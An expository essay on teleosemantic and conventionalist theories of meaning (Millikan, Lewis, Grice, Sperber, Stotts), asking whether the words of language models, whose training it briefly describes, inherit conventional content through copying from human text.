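# How copying and convention give words their content, and whether language models inherit it

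## Background on signs, functions and language models

The English word "water" refers to a particular liquid, but nothing in its sound or spelling explains why. One family of theories in the philosophy of language attributes a word's meaning to its history, in which speakers copied the word from earlier speakers and kept doing so because it was useful to both speakers and listeners. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce words after training on very large amounts of human writing, so these theories also bear on whether a model's words mean anything.

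In *Brains in a vat* (1981), Hilary Putnam gave the standard example of a pattern without meaning. He imagined an ant crawling over sand and, by chance, leaving a trail that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam thought most people would deny, on reflection, that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, since it had never seen him or a picture of him and had no intention of depicting him.

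In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) replaced the picture with a sentence. Ants at a picnic trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, a real mathematician, since it was Gödel who proved incompleteness. The ants have made no claim.

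Two things could explain the difference: Luke meant to tell someone something, and he took the name "Peano" from other people, whose use of it goes back through others to Peano himself. Shape cannot explain it, because the shapes are the same. Nor can acquaintance with Peano, since Luke never met him and, in the example, has read only one short article about him, which contains one false sentence. In ordinary speech the intention and the history occur together, so it rarely matters which one explains the difference. A language model may have only the history, since it takes its words from people but may have no intentions.

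### Content and error

The content of a sign is what the sign is about, and a sign with content can be wrong. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, used two examples to show that not everything we call "meaning" can be wrong in this way. Spots on the skin can mean measles, but if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles and the doctor made a mistake. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that when the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second kind, which words also have, nonnatural.

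One obvious way to explain what the bell means is by correlation, since three rings usually go with a full bus. The simplest theory of this kind, called the crude causal theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, holds that a mental state represents the presence of some thing if and only if that thing always causes the state. Suppose that cats normally cause Joan to believe that a cat is there, and that a small fox then causes the same belief. Joan is mistaken, but the crude theory implies that she isn't. Because foxes are now among the causes of her belief, its content has to be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a truth. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) make the same point about a frog with a neural state that flies usually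 cause and bees sometimes cause: on a simple causal theory, the state would represent "fly or bee", and the frog would never be wrong.

Changing "always" to "usually" allows for Joan's mistake but creates another problem. Beavers slap their tails on the water when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Because a needless dive wastes only a little energy and a missed warning may be fatal, a jumpy beaver could do well even if most of its slaps followed harmless noises. The slap would then correlate best with harmless noises, but its content would still be danger. Error requires a standard for what should happen, and the frequency of what does happen cannot supply that standard on its own.

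### Proper functions

Biology has roughly the right kind of standard. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart too diseased to pump still has that function. The diseased heart is therefore failing at something, whereas a stone isn't failing when it doesn't pump blood, because that was never its function.

Functions are hard to explain without appealing to a designer. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what the part contributes to the capacities of a larger system. Scientists do often explain things this way, but on this definition a part must be able to perform its function in order to have it, so a failing heart that can no longer pump does not have the function of pumping. The definition also arguably gives clouds the function of making rain, as parts of the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose.

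Ruth Millikan, whose theory of language is the fullest version of the copying view, looked to history instead. The proper function of an item, in her term, is the effect of earlier items of its kind that explains why more of them came to exist. Hearts exist today because the hearts of our ancestors pumped blood and so kept those ancestors alive to reproduce. Hearts also thump, but the thumping did nothing to bring later hearts about. In Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, the rough definition has two branches, and an item needs to satisfy only one:

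- The item is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that had some effect, partly because of the very features that the copying preserved, and the item exists because they had that effect.
- The item is the product of a device that has this effect as its own proper function, and that normally achieves the effect by producing items of this sort.

Functions under the second branch are called "derived". Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, give the example of a chameleon. Its skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever displayed, and that pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the pigment-changing mechanism is for hiding it. A theory of language also has to explain how new things can have functions, since people constantly produce new sentences.

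If molecules drifting at random happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump but, by Millikan's definition, would have no proper function. It would not be a copy of any earlier heart, and no device with a function would have made it. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Theories that consider only present structure and dispositions give the double's heart the same function as the original's, which seems obviously right to many. Millikan answered that she was offering a theoretical definition, like a chemist's identification of water with H2O, rather than analysing the everyday concept of function. Such a definition may overrule first impressions, as it does with fool's gold. She also held that accidental doubles do not in fact occur, and that in the actual world the right present features are an infallible sign of the right history, much as red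 litmus paper is a sign of acid.

The ant's trail resembles a drawing by accident, and it is simple enough that chance could produce it. A language model's output is a more awkward case for the litmus comparison, because it has many of the current features of meaningful text, but people disagree about whether it also has the right history.

### The bee dance

Theories that derive content from functions are called teleosemantics. Millikan's version begins with a producer that makes a sign and a consumer that responds to it, which evolution or learning has fitted to each other. In the beaver example, the producer is the beaver that slaps its tail and the consumers are the beavers that dive.

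The honeybee's waggle dance has more structure. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the length and direction of her waggling run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. The watching bees are the consumers. Mechanisms inside them turn the pattern of the dance into a flight, and the function of those mechanisms is to get the bees to nectar.

To identify the content of a particular bee's dance, we ask how past dances helped watching bees find nectar. The explanation has to mention that the length and direction of the dancer's run corresponded to the distance and direction of the nectar. Millikan calls this correspondence a mapping rule. The content of today's dance is the state of affairs that the rule pairs with it, namely that there is nectar at a particular place. If a farmer has mown the meadow since the bee left it, her dance still has the same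 content, but it is wrong, and the bees that follow it find no nectar.

The mapping rule also excludes conditions such as oxygen from the dance's content. Bees need oxygen to reach nectar, so a full explanation of their success has to include it. But the dance does not vary with the oxygen, a point Ryder and colleagues make about the beaver's slap, and no rule pairs different dances with different amounts of it. Because the rule covers a whole system of possible dances, it also gives content to a dance for a spot where no bee has foraged before. Similarly, when one name replaces another in a sentence, the state of affairs that has to hold for the sentence to be true changes correspondingly.

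Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about how precisely functions fix content. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, most of which are edible. Millikan looks to the consumer, the system that catches prey, and concludes that the frog's visual signal represents frog food, because past tongue-shots nourished frogs only when they hit food. Karen Neander emphasizes the information that a sensory system has the function of carrying, which suggests a content closer to what the frog's eye can detect. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it on Millikan's view, but perhaps not on Neander's. Both views still allow the frog to make some mistakes, which an account based on correlation could not.

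Natural selection fitted dancing bees and watching bees to each other. Millikan's definition of function does not mention genes, so it can also cover the English word "water", which was not fitted to its speakers in this way. The definition requires that earlier items had an effect and that later items exist because of that effect. Individual learning can meet this requirement. When an animal repeats a movement because it brought food before, the function of the repeated movement is to get food. Practices that people copy from each other can also meet it. An apprentice ties a knot the way her teacher does, and the teacher's knot survived in the trade because knots of that form held. Millikan counted learned behaviours, customs, words and grammatical forms among the things with proper functions. On her account, a word's function is whatever effect keeps speakers producing it and hearers responding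 to it.

### What words mean and what speakers mean

What a word means in a public language differs from what someone uses it to get across. Saul Kripke took this distinction from Grice and pursued it in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), and *Kripke on Donnellan* repeats his example of two burglars. One says to the other, "The cops are around the corner." The words mean that the police are around the corner, but the burglar may well mean that it is time to leave. If the police are actually three streets away, the sentence is false, even if leaving is good advice.

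The conventional content of words is what they mean in a language such as English. Speaker's meaning is what someone means by using them on a particular occasion, and Grice analysed it in terms of intention. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when they produce it intending to cause some effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. Grice also suspected that speaker's meaning was more basic than conventional content, and that the standard meaning of a sign had to come from what people generally intend by it. Millikan instead holds that words have functions of their own, which come from their history and which they keep even when a speaker has something else in mind.

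On Grice's analysis, whether a language model means anything by its words depends on whether it has intentions towards an audience. Whether the words themselves have conventional content is a separate question and could have a different answer. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers.

### How a language model is made

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the network computes. Developers start with a network that does nothing useful, then run an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time over an enormous number of examples.

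In the first stage, text training (engineers call it pre-training), the examples come from books, websites, articles and computer code, often amounting to trillions of words. Software first cuts the text into units, each a whole word or a piece of one. Engineers call these units "tokens". Philosophers use the same word for a single occurrence of a sign, so "text unit" is the safer name. For each position in the text, the network takes in the preceding units and assigns a probability to every unit that could come next:

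P(uᵢ | u₁, u₂, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the unit at position i. The procedure then compares these probabilities with the unit that follows in the text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that unit. If the text reads "To be or not to be", the error for the last "be" is about 0.1 if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the network gave it 0.01. The procedure shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to further examples.

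Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each unit of text into a list of numbers and revises that list, layer by layer, based on the other units in the passage. This lets the network connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". Millière and Buckner describe the result of training on text as a highly capable completion engine that is hardly useful as it stands. It continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

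Developers therefore train the model further, usually starting with a curated collection of prompts and good responses, from which it learns the format of a conversation. Feedback training comes next. In its best-known form, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. Ratings can also come from another model, and some rewards are automatic, as when a program the model wrote passes its tests. In feedback training, the model succeeds by producing something that earns a good rating or reward, rather than by matching what some person had already written, as it did during text training.

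To generate text, the model uses the same network, but its weights no longer change. The network takes a user's prompt and assigns probabilities to the possible next units. The software picks a probable one, adds it to the end, and feeds the lengthened text back in, repeating these steps until the response is complete. The model does not look up its sentences in a store of old ones. Models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but as Millière and Buckner note, they also produce text that appears nowhere in that text.

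The name "Peano" may well appear many thousands of times in such a model's training text, nearly always because a person was writing about Peano. Like Luke, the model has had no direct contact with Peano. Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots", while Mandelkern and Linzen think that the history of the words in the training text may be enough to connect a model's words to the world. Suppose a model generates "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Do its words carry their English content, so that the sentence is false as Luke's was, or do they have only the form of English words, like the trail in the sand?

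## How words are copied, and what makes the copying conventional

Luke wrote "Peano" because other people had used the name before him, whereas the ants' trail matched earlier writing only by chance. To separate copies from chance likenesses, Millikan defined a relation she called "reproduction" early in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984).

### What counts as a copy

One item, B, is a reproduction of another item, A, if it meets three conditions:

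- B shares some definite properties with A, such as a particular shape or sequence of sounds.
- Natural laws, operating in the circumstances, explain why A and B share those properties.
- The same laws link a range of possible properties of A to matching properties of B, and the causation runs directly from A to B. If A had been different within that range, B would have been different in the same way.

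Every copy is a copy only in certain respects. Millikan's example in *Em defesa da linguagem pública* (2015), the Portuguese version of her essay *In Defense of Public Language*, is a black-and-white photocopier. The pattern of light and dark on the new page comes from the original, so a smudge on the original will appear on the copy. The colour and texture come from the paper in the tray, so the machine hasn't reproduced them even if they match the original. Two photocopies of the same letter aren't reproductions of each other, because the letter caused both and neither copy caused the other.

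A person's handshake can be a copy even if that person has never seen one. Johnny's mother tells him to shake hands when he meets people, but only because other people do it. If they rubbed noses, she would have told him to rub noses, so Johnny's handshake depends on earlier handshakes and is an indirect reproduction of them. Millikan also allows that a thing can be copied by fitting something new to its matching part. Jim makes a nut to fit Jon's bolt, and Jan then makes a new bolt to fit Jim's nut. Jan has reproduced the thread of Jon's bolt, although she may never have seen it. Someone could learn to shake hands this way too, by fitting her hand to the hands people held out to her. Millikan thinks some patterns in language probably spread like this.

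Suppose a one-year-old tries to say "dog" and it comes out as "gog". She has copied the vowel and the last consonant. Her voice is much higher than her father's because of the size of her vocal tract, so she has not copied his pitch. In a French family she would have tried to say "chien" instead. She has probably heard the word from several people, but hers can still be a copy, since a copy can take different features from different originals. She can also copy relations. If she says "gog" when the family's dog comes in, and does so because her parents say "dog" on such occasions, she has copied the link between the sound and the animal as well as the sound.

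Independent invention fails the test. Suppose a diver in Norway and a diver in Chile, who have never met and have no acquaintances in common, both start tapping their masks to report a leak. Their gestures look the same because they have the same equipment and the same problem. But if the Norwegian had waved instead, the Chilean would still have tapped. A third diver who learns the gesture by watching the Norwegian reproduces his gesture and not the Chilean's.

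Inherited features also fail this test. Millikan's eyes are blue because of her genes, which are copies of her parents' genes. Nothing copied her parents' eyes, and if jaundice had turned her mother's eyes yellow, her own would have stayed blue. Matthen makes a similar point in *Millikan's Historical Kinds* about a tiger's stripes, whose nearest cause is the tiger's genes, not its parents' stripes. Strictly speaking, then, a heart isn't a reproduction of an earlier heart. Millikan puts hearts in a separate kind of family, whose members come from copied genes that have the function of producing them. Words are simpler, because earlier uses of "dog" are themselves among the causes of later ones.

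None of the three conditions requires intention or awareness. A photocopier copies without either, and people pick up accents without noticing. So it makes sense to ask whether a language model's training could count as copying.

### Lineages of words

Reproductions of reproductions form a lineage. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* (Matczak 2022) gives the example of the exclamation "Fire!", whose lineage is the history of all its uses. Which word a token belongs to depends on its lineage, and neither spelling nor sound is a reliable guide. The "ear" of corn and the "ear" on a person's head come from different Old English words, so they are two lineages that now have the same form. A single lineage can also change form over time. "Lord" descends from the Old English "hlafweard", the keeper of the bread, and the two forms have little in common, although speakers copied most of what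 they heard at each step.

Millikan thinks of a public language as a tangle of such lineages. She agrees with the linguist Noam Chomsky that speech does not divide neatly into German, Dutch and French. People on the German side of the Dutch border can talk with their Dutch neighbours, and some people know conventions that others don't. Chomsky concluded that the idea of a public language is useless to science. Millikan replies that the lineages consist of actual exchanges between speakers and hearers, which we can study much as biologists study lineages of organisms.

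The philosopher David Kaplan came to a similar view in *Words* (1990), without a theory of functions. He proposed that a word exists in time, whereas the usual view treats it as an abstract pattern and each utterance as an instance of it. On his account, a word's stages are its utterances and inscriptions, and the periods when people hold it in memory. A speaker hears a name, stores it, and later passes it on, intending to repeat the name she heard. On this view, David Kaplan and David Lewis have different first names that sound the same, because the two chains of repetition go back to different namings.

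Since intention links the utterances in Kaplan's chains, resemblance matters very little. A speaker could distort a name almost beyond recognition and still have said it, as long as she meant to repeat it. John Hawthorne and Ernie Lepore objected in *On Words* (2011) that an utterance must also meet some standard of performance to count as an utterance of a given word. This seems right, since someone who tries to say "Peano" but only coughs hasn't said the name.

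Millikan's definition correctly excludes the cough, which shares none of the relevant properties with earlier uses of "Peano". It also covers people who repeat a word without intending to. But it has a milder version of Kaplan's problem, because it doesn't settle how much a token must share with its models to belong to their lineage. Most parents would accept "gog" as "dog", but it is hard to say exactly how far a sound can differ from "dog" and still count as the word.

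### Weight of precedent

People copy many things that aren't conventions. An apprentice who copies her teacher's knot because it holds better than any other is learning a skill. If a dozen knots would hold equally well, and she ties this one because others in her trade do, the knot is conventional. In the abstract of her paper *Language Conventions Made Simple*, Millikan gives two conditions: conventions are reproduced patterns, and they spread "due partly to weight of precedent" rather than because they are better suited to some function.

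*Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* (Millikan 2021) gives a more exact test for patterns that have a function. Such a pattern is conventional if a different one would have served the same function had it spread through the culture just as widely. Driving on the left passes this test, and so does the word "dog", since "perro" serves the same function in Spanish. The techniques handed down by different schools of violin playing are a borderline case. Each technique produces a slightly different sound, but one school's techniques, taken together, work about as well as another's. Some conventions, such as the bride throwing her bouquet, have no obvious function, and people follow them only because of precedent.

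Epstein (2006), in *Review of Ruth Millikan, Language*, found this account plausible but too quick. Millikan also wrote that people regard a pattern as conventional only if they think it has little tendency to emerge without precedent. Epstein pointed out that a society might easily start driving on the right but might never discover that rubbing sticks together makes fire. By that measure, rubbing sticks together to make fire looks more conventional than driving on the right, which is backwards.

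Epstein also imagined a man who washes his floor with ammonia and his hands with water because everybody else does. He correctly believes that other people have tried the alternatives and found that this works best. He follows precedent, but he treats it as evidence, and his habit doesn't seem conventional.

Millikan's test is whether an alternative would work as well if it were equally widespread, and it gives the right answer in both cases. Driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it, but ammonia would still hurt people's hands if everyone washed with it. The test does less well with another of Epstein's problems. People who know only one way to make fire don't seem to be following a convention when they use it, even if another method would have worked as well. This suggests that following a convention requires knowing about alternatives, but someone who has never heard of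 chopsticks does follow a convention when she eats with a knife and fork.

These difficulties hardly matter for most words. "Dog", "chien" and "perro" would serve equally well in the same community, and a child who can learn one can learn the others. A word like "cuckoo", which imitates the bird's call, is less arbitrary, because people who had forgotten it might well invent it again.

A pattern can meet Millikan's two conditions even if most people ignore it. Drinking green beer on St Patrick's Day is conventional, although many people who know of the custom don't follow it. For some customs, looking for a smaller group in which everyone follows them is circular, since the only group that regularly hands out cigars when a boy is born, for example, may be the people who do so. Similarly, "tap", "faucet" and "spigot" are all conventional names for the same fixture, but there is no group whose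 members all regularly use all three.

Millikan also doesn't think that a convention is a rule people must obey. A chess player can stop in the middle of a game and play dolls with the pieces without breaking any rule of chess, because the rules only define what counts as continuing the game. A tournament may forbid her to stop, but that is a rule of the tournament. Similarly, someone in London who calls a dog a "perro" hasn't broken a law of English, though she has failed if she was trying to follow the English convention.

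*Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms* (Staudacher 2010) argues that conventions alone don't explain how words get their meanings. It begins with Humpty Dumpty, who claims that a word means whatever he chooses. No single person can give a word its meaning in a public language, yet people do give words their meanings. Staudacher's solution adds social norms, in which some people have more power than others. A teacher, for example, can mark a pupil's use of a word as wrong, but the pupil usually can't do the same to the teacher. Millikan can accept that such corrections influence which uses survive. She denies only that the threat of correction is what makes a use conventional. Cases like wearing white for tennis support her on this point, since many players do it although nobody minds if they don't.

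### Lewis's definition of convention

David Lewis, the philosopher whose account is Millikan's main rival, started from a problem that W. V. Quine had raised. People could not have created language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree. David Hume had already suggested an answer, that languages arise gradually by convention, "without any explicit promise" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Convention* (1969), Lewis used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain how this could happen.

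Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. It doesn't matter to them which side they keep to, provided that they both keep to their own left or both to their own right. In the version of this game in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), each driver gets a payoff of 1 if they coordinate and 0 if they don't. The first number in each cell is Driver 1's payoff and the second is Driver 2's:

| | Driver 2 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps right |
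|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two combinations of choices are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by switching sides alone. Both give the same payoffs, so each driver has to guess what the other will do. If Driver 1 thinks that Driver 2 will keep left with probability p, her expected payoff is p for keeping left and 1 − p for keeping right, so she should keep left whenever p is greater than 1/2. If drivers have usually kept left in the past, p will be high and she will keep left too, which gives the next driver even more reason to do the same.

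Lewis built his definition around this feedback. In its later form, from *Languages and Language* (1975), a regularity in action, or in action and belief, is a convention in a population if the following conditions hold, with at most a few exceptions:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform.
3. This belief gives everyone a good and decisive reason to conform too.
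4. People prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone except one person. A single driver on the wrong side is a danger to all the others.
5. There is at least one alternative regularity that would have met conditions 3 and 4, and people can't normally conform to both.
6. All these facts are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

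The 1969 version covered only actions. In place of the third condition, it required people to have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Lewis later included beliefs because he wanted his account of language to cover hearers, who often respond to what they hear by believing it rather than doing anything.

To apply the definition to meaning, Lewis treated a language as a function that assigns each sentence the conditions under which it is true. There are endlessly many such functions, and English is one of them. A convention of truthfulness and trust makes it the language of a particular population, and people keep up this convention because they want to communicate. Speakers are truthful in English if they try not to say an English sentence unless it is true in English. Hearers are trusting in English if they expect this of speakers, and so tend to believe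 that the sentences they hear are true.

Suppose Ann wants Ben to know whether it is raining. Ben will believe her if she says "It is raining", so she has a reason to be truthful and say it only if it is. Ben knows that people generally say it only when it is raining, so he has a reason to trust her. If everyone had used the same sounds to report snow, they would have had equally good reasons to continue, so the fifth condition holds too.

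Most English sentences create a difficulty for this account, because nobody will ever use them. Another possible language matches English on every sentence that anyone ever utters or hears, but assigns absurd truth conditions to all the rest. People are just as truthful and trusting in that language as they are in English. Lewis later replied that the unused sentences get their meanings from the grammar that extends the used part of the language in the most straightforward way. This is reasonable, but it means the convention alone does not settle the meaning of every sentence. Millikan starts with words and grammatical forms, each with its own lineage. A new sentence can get its function from its parts, much as the chameleon's new pattern gets its function from the mechanism that produced it.

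### Cases that divide Lewis and Millikan

Matczak sums up the difference by saying that for Lewis, conventions work because people generally follow them, while for Millikan, people generally follow them because they work. This summary is helpful for words and traffic, but it doesn't fit all of Millikan's conventions, since some, like the bouquet, have no apparent function and some have few followers.

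Green beer is a convention on Millikan's account but probably not on Lewis's, unless nearly everyone in some population drinks it. The two accounts disagree in the opposite direction about explicit agreements. If two climbers agree that three tugs on the rope will mean "pull me up", and both expect to stick to this, they may have a convention in Lewis's sense before the first tug. On Millikan's account the first tug isn't conventional, because there is no earlier tug for it to reproduce. She also accepts that a practice isn't a convention if people follow it only because it is written in a statute, without copying each other. Lewis's verdict on the climbers seems closer to ordinary usage. But few words begin with an explicit agreement, and those that do have to spread by copying if they are to last.

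Lies, sarcasm and metaphor matter more for language. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a storm isn't being truthful in English. Lewis can treat her remark as one of the exceptions his conditions allow, or as an utterance outside serious literal speech. Millikan thinks philosophers have wasted much effort looking for a subtle regularity that covers all such uses. On Millikan's account, the sarcastic speaker has copied the words, and they keep their usual function even if she uses them for something else.

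Lewis and Millikan disagree most about what people must know to follow a convention. Lewis's conditions require people to have beliefs about what others do and know. Millikan holds that people can follow a convention without realising it. Her example is the distance at which people stand when they talk. If you stand too close, the other person steps back, and in time you learn the usual distance as a skill. She adds that everyone in a country might learn to drive on the same side merely as a way to avoid oncoming cars.

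The philosopher Megan Stotts also rejects the knowledge requirement, but she leaves standing distance out of her case because the evidence doesn't settle whether it is conventional. She argues instead that requiring people to know that they and others conform would exclude some of the central conventions of meaning. For example, native English speakers use "a" and "the" very consistently, but few can describe the pattern, and many who try describe it wrongly.

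Lewis allowed the knowledge to be potential, meaning that people could work it out by thinking hard. But thinking hard doesn't always give speakers the right account of "the". Others have proposed that practical know-how is enough. In that case, the requirement is little more than being able to use the word as others do, which no one disputes.

Lewis's conditions look even more demanding when applied to infants. Moore (2012), in *Imitation and conventional communication*, points out that a child has to take part in conventions to learn her first words. At that age she is unlikely to have beliefs about what everyone knows that everyone knows. Moore argues that accounts like Lewis's require more than is necessary, and that children can learn linguistic conventions by imitation. A defender of Lewis could reply that the convention exists among the adults and the child is still in the process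 of joining it. That reply answers the objection about infants, but not Stotts's argument, which applies to competent adults.

Stotts disagrees with Millikan on two points. She rejects the claim that most linguistic conventions involve coordination between people, and she thinks the notion of reproduction adds needless complications. By her definition, doing A is conventional in a group if copying of A is widespread and interconnected there, people copy A as a way of doing some further thing B, and there are other equally good and accessible ways of doing B. For a word, A is producing the sound, and B is getting other people to involve some object or relation in what they are doing. Saying "dog", for example, is an English speaker's way of bringing dogs into someone else's activities.

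Because the alternative must be accessible, the method used by Epstein's fire-makers isn't conventional if they know of no other and have no means of finding one. But Stotts also makes conventions relative to groups in which the copying is widespread, which Millikan had avoided because of cases like the cigars. This matters little for words, since we usually want to know what a word means among some particular people. Whether Stotts is right about coordination depends on how speakers and hearers keep a word in use. That process also gives the word what Millikan calls its stabilizing function.

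### Reconstruction instead of copying

Millikan and Stotts both assume that people copy words. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people copy much less of their culture than we tend to think. In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), he argued against the theory that culture consists of "memes", units that replicate as genes do. Sperber argued that in replication, the original must cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original, and the process that produces the copy must get the information that makes them alike from the original.

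Contagious laughter meets only the first two of these conditions. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound similar, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber thought that much learning is partly like this. People get incomplete evidence and reconstruct the rest from what they already know and how their minds work. Their errors tend towards forms that people find easy to understand, remember or produce, which Sperber called attractors.

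Attractors would help to explain why traditions last. If each person in a chain preserves a feature with a probability of 0.95, the chance that it passes through 50 people unchanged is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Traditions often survive far longer chains than this. A feature can last despite poor individual copies if each person who receives a distorted version tends to restore the usual one. Words also have some protection because a child hears "dog" from many people, so one speaker's slip has little effect on her.

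Language seems to support Sperber, because children hear only speech and have to construct the grammar and the word meanings themselves. Millikan's definition allows for much of this construction. She states in *Em defesa da linguagem pública* that a language faculty that imposes a universal grammar can still reproduce linguistic forms. Her conditions allow any mechanism, as long as the right differences in the model would have led to matching differences in the copy. *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* likewise treats her theory as a framework that needs particular psychological mechanisms to complement it, and reconstruction could be one of them.

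The definition also fits Sperber's view of laughter. If the first person had laughed at a slightly higher pitch, the second person's laugh would have been the same, so it isn't a reproduction in that respect. The sound of "dog" is reproduced, because even though a child may well reconstruct it from speech sounds she has already learned, what she has heard determines which of those sounds she uses and in which order. A child who says "goed" has reproduced the verb "go" and the "-ed" ending from different models, and the definition rightly doesn't imply that she has reproduced "went".

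It is harder to say how far children copy a word's meaning. They seem ready to assume that a new word for an animal applies to the whole animal, and to other animals of the same kind. If adults had used "dog" for cats, a child would have learned to use it for cats. But if they had used it for dogs on weekdays and cats on Sundays, she might still have learned the ordinary meaning. Her use of the word therefore depends on theirs, and reproduces their link between word and thing, only within the range of meanings she is inclined to consider. Outside that range, her own mind supplies the content.

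So the definition stands, but Sperber's objection limits what we can conclude from it. Some features of words may last or spread for reasons that have nothing to do with a proper function. For example, the past tense of "help" was once "holp". "Helped" didn't convey the meaning any better, and it probably replaced "holp" because the regular pattern is easier to learn and recall. The survival of a feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has a function.

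Attractors also reduce the weight of precedent, since a pattern that minds readily produce would probably come back if people forgot it. Any community that lives with dogs may be likely to invent a word for them again if it lost the old one, but English speakers would have no particular reason to choose the sound "dog" again.

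## How speakers' and hearers' responses give a sign its function and truth conditions

Copying explains why English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien", but it doesn't explain why either word has lasted. People would soon stop copying a word that had no effect on anyone. Millikan explains why words last in terms of hearers as much as speakers, and she bases her account of content on this explanation.

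### The loop between speakers and hearers

Ann looks out of the window and says to Ben, who is about to leave, "It is raining." Ben believes her, takes an umbrella and stays dry. Ann wanted him to know about the rain, and now he does, so both have a reason to do the same thing next time. In general terms, the process has four steps:

1. A speaker wants to have some effect on a hearer, and produces a form that she has copied from other speakers.
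2. The hearer responds in the way he has learned to respond to that form.
3. Often enough, this response gives both of them something they want.
4. Speakers therefore keep producing the form and hearers keep responding to it in the same way, so the next speaker can rely on the response.

In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, Millikan defines a form's stabilizing function as a function that, when the form performs it, tends to encourage speakers to keep using the form and hearers to keep giving the same response. It is a kind of proper function. An effect that benefits only speakers can't be a stabilizing function, because hearers would have no reason to keep responding.

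Hearers' responses have a history too, but hearers rarely copy them from each other. Ben didn't learn to understand "rain" by watching other people understand it, since there is very little to see. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains that hearers repeat a response because it has benefited them. Adults talk to a child in ways that worked on earlier hearers, so the child gains most if she learns to respond as those hearers did. When she begins to speak, she expects the same responses from other people. Millikan compares this fit between speakers and hearers, which learning produces, to the fit that natural selection produced between the infant's mouth and the mother's nipple.

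Speakers and hearers don't need to know that this is happening. If you smile at someone whenever he blinks, he may start to blink more often without noticing, and his blinks then have a function he doesn't know about. Similarly, when a small child says "More juice!", one function of her words is to make her father believe that she wants juice. She may not yet have the concept of a belief, let alone an intention to produce one.

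### Statements, commands and nouns

Millikan's clearest examples of stabilizing functions are the grammatical moods, the sentence patterns that mark statements, commands and questions. The function of the indicative, the mood used for statements, is to produce true beliefs in hearers. Speakers may use it to help, to warn or to show off, but they nearly always want the hearer to believe them. Hearers benefit mostly when the belief is true. A child could not learn to understand a language if too many sentences she heard were false, because she would find no stable connection between the sentences and the world.

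The function of the imperative mood is to get hearers to do what the speaker tells them. The benefit to hearers is less obvious. Someone who follows the instruction "Turn left at the church" may get where she wants to go, and an employee who follows orders gets paid. Millikan thinks pleasing the speaker is usually reward enough. The function of questions is to get true answers.

On this account, Ben follows a convention when he believes Ann, because her sentence is the first half of a pattern that people reproduce and his belief is the second. His belief can be conventional even though he can't choose whether to believe her. Millikan also counts the distance people keep in conversation as a convention, and they don't usually choose that either. Exclamations are different, because "Ouch!" is a conventional way to express pain but doesn't call for any particular response.

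A noun rarely has an effect on its own, so we have to describe its function by what it contributes to sentences. "The dog is outside", "Feed the dog" and "Where is the dog?" have different functions, but in each of them "dog" directs the hearer's mind to dogs. Borg (2018), in *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*, quotes Millikan's explanation of why the word keeps this role. Speakers would eventually stop using "dog" to call attention to dogs if it never had that effect on hearers. Hearers would unlearn the habit of thinking of dogs when they heard the word if speakers never used it to convey anything about dogs.

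### Why lies and failures don't break the loop

A form's stabilizing function can be something it does only occasionally. The blink reflex protects the eye from flying objects, although most of the things that set it off would not have hit the eye. The reflex persists because the occasional success is valuable enough and a blink takes little effort. Millikan makes the same point about a child who teases for sweets. Her parents may refuse nine times out of ten, but getting sweets the tenth time is enough to keep her trying.

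How often a form has to succeed depends on what people gain when it does and lose when it doesn't. Suppose that a hearer gains b from believing a true sentence of some kind, loses c from believing a false one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring it. If a proportion q of these sentences are true, believing them pays on average when

qb > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c/(b + c)

If a true weather report helps as much as a false one harms, more than half of the reports must be true for hearers to benefit from believing them. But if escaping a fire helps a hundred times as much as a needless walk to the exit harms, hearers benefit on average from responding to shouts of "Fire!" even if only one in a hundred is true. Hearers can also learn whom to trust, so they can keep believing their friends in a town full of liars.

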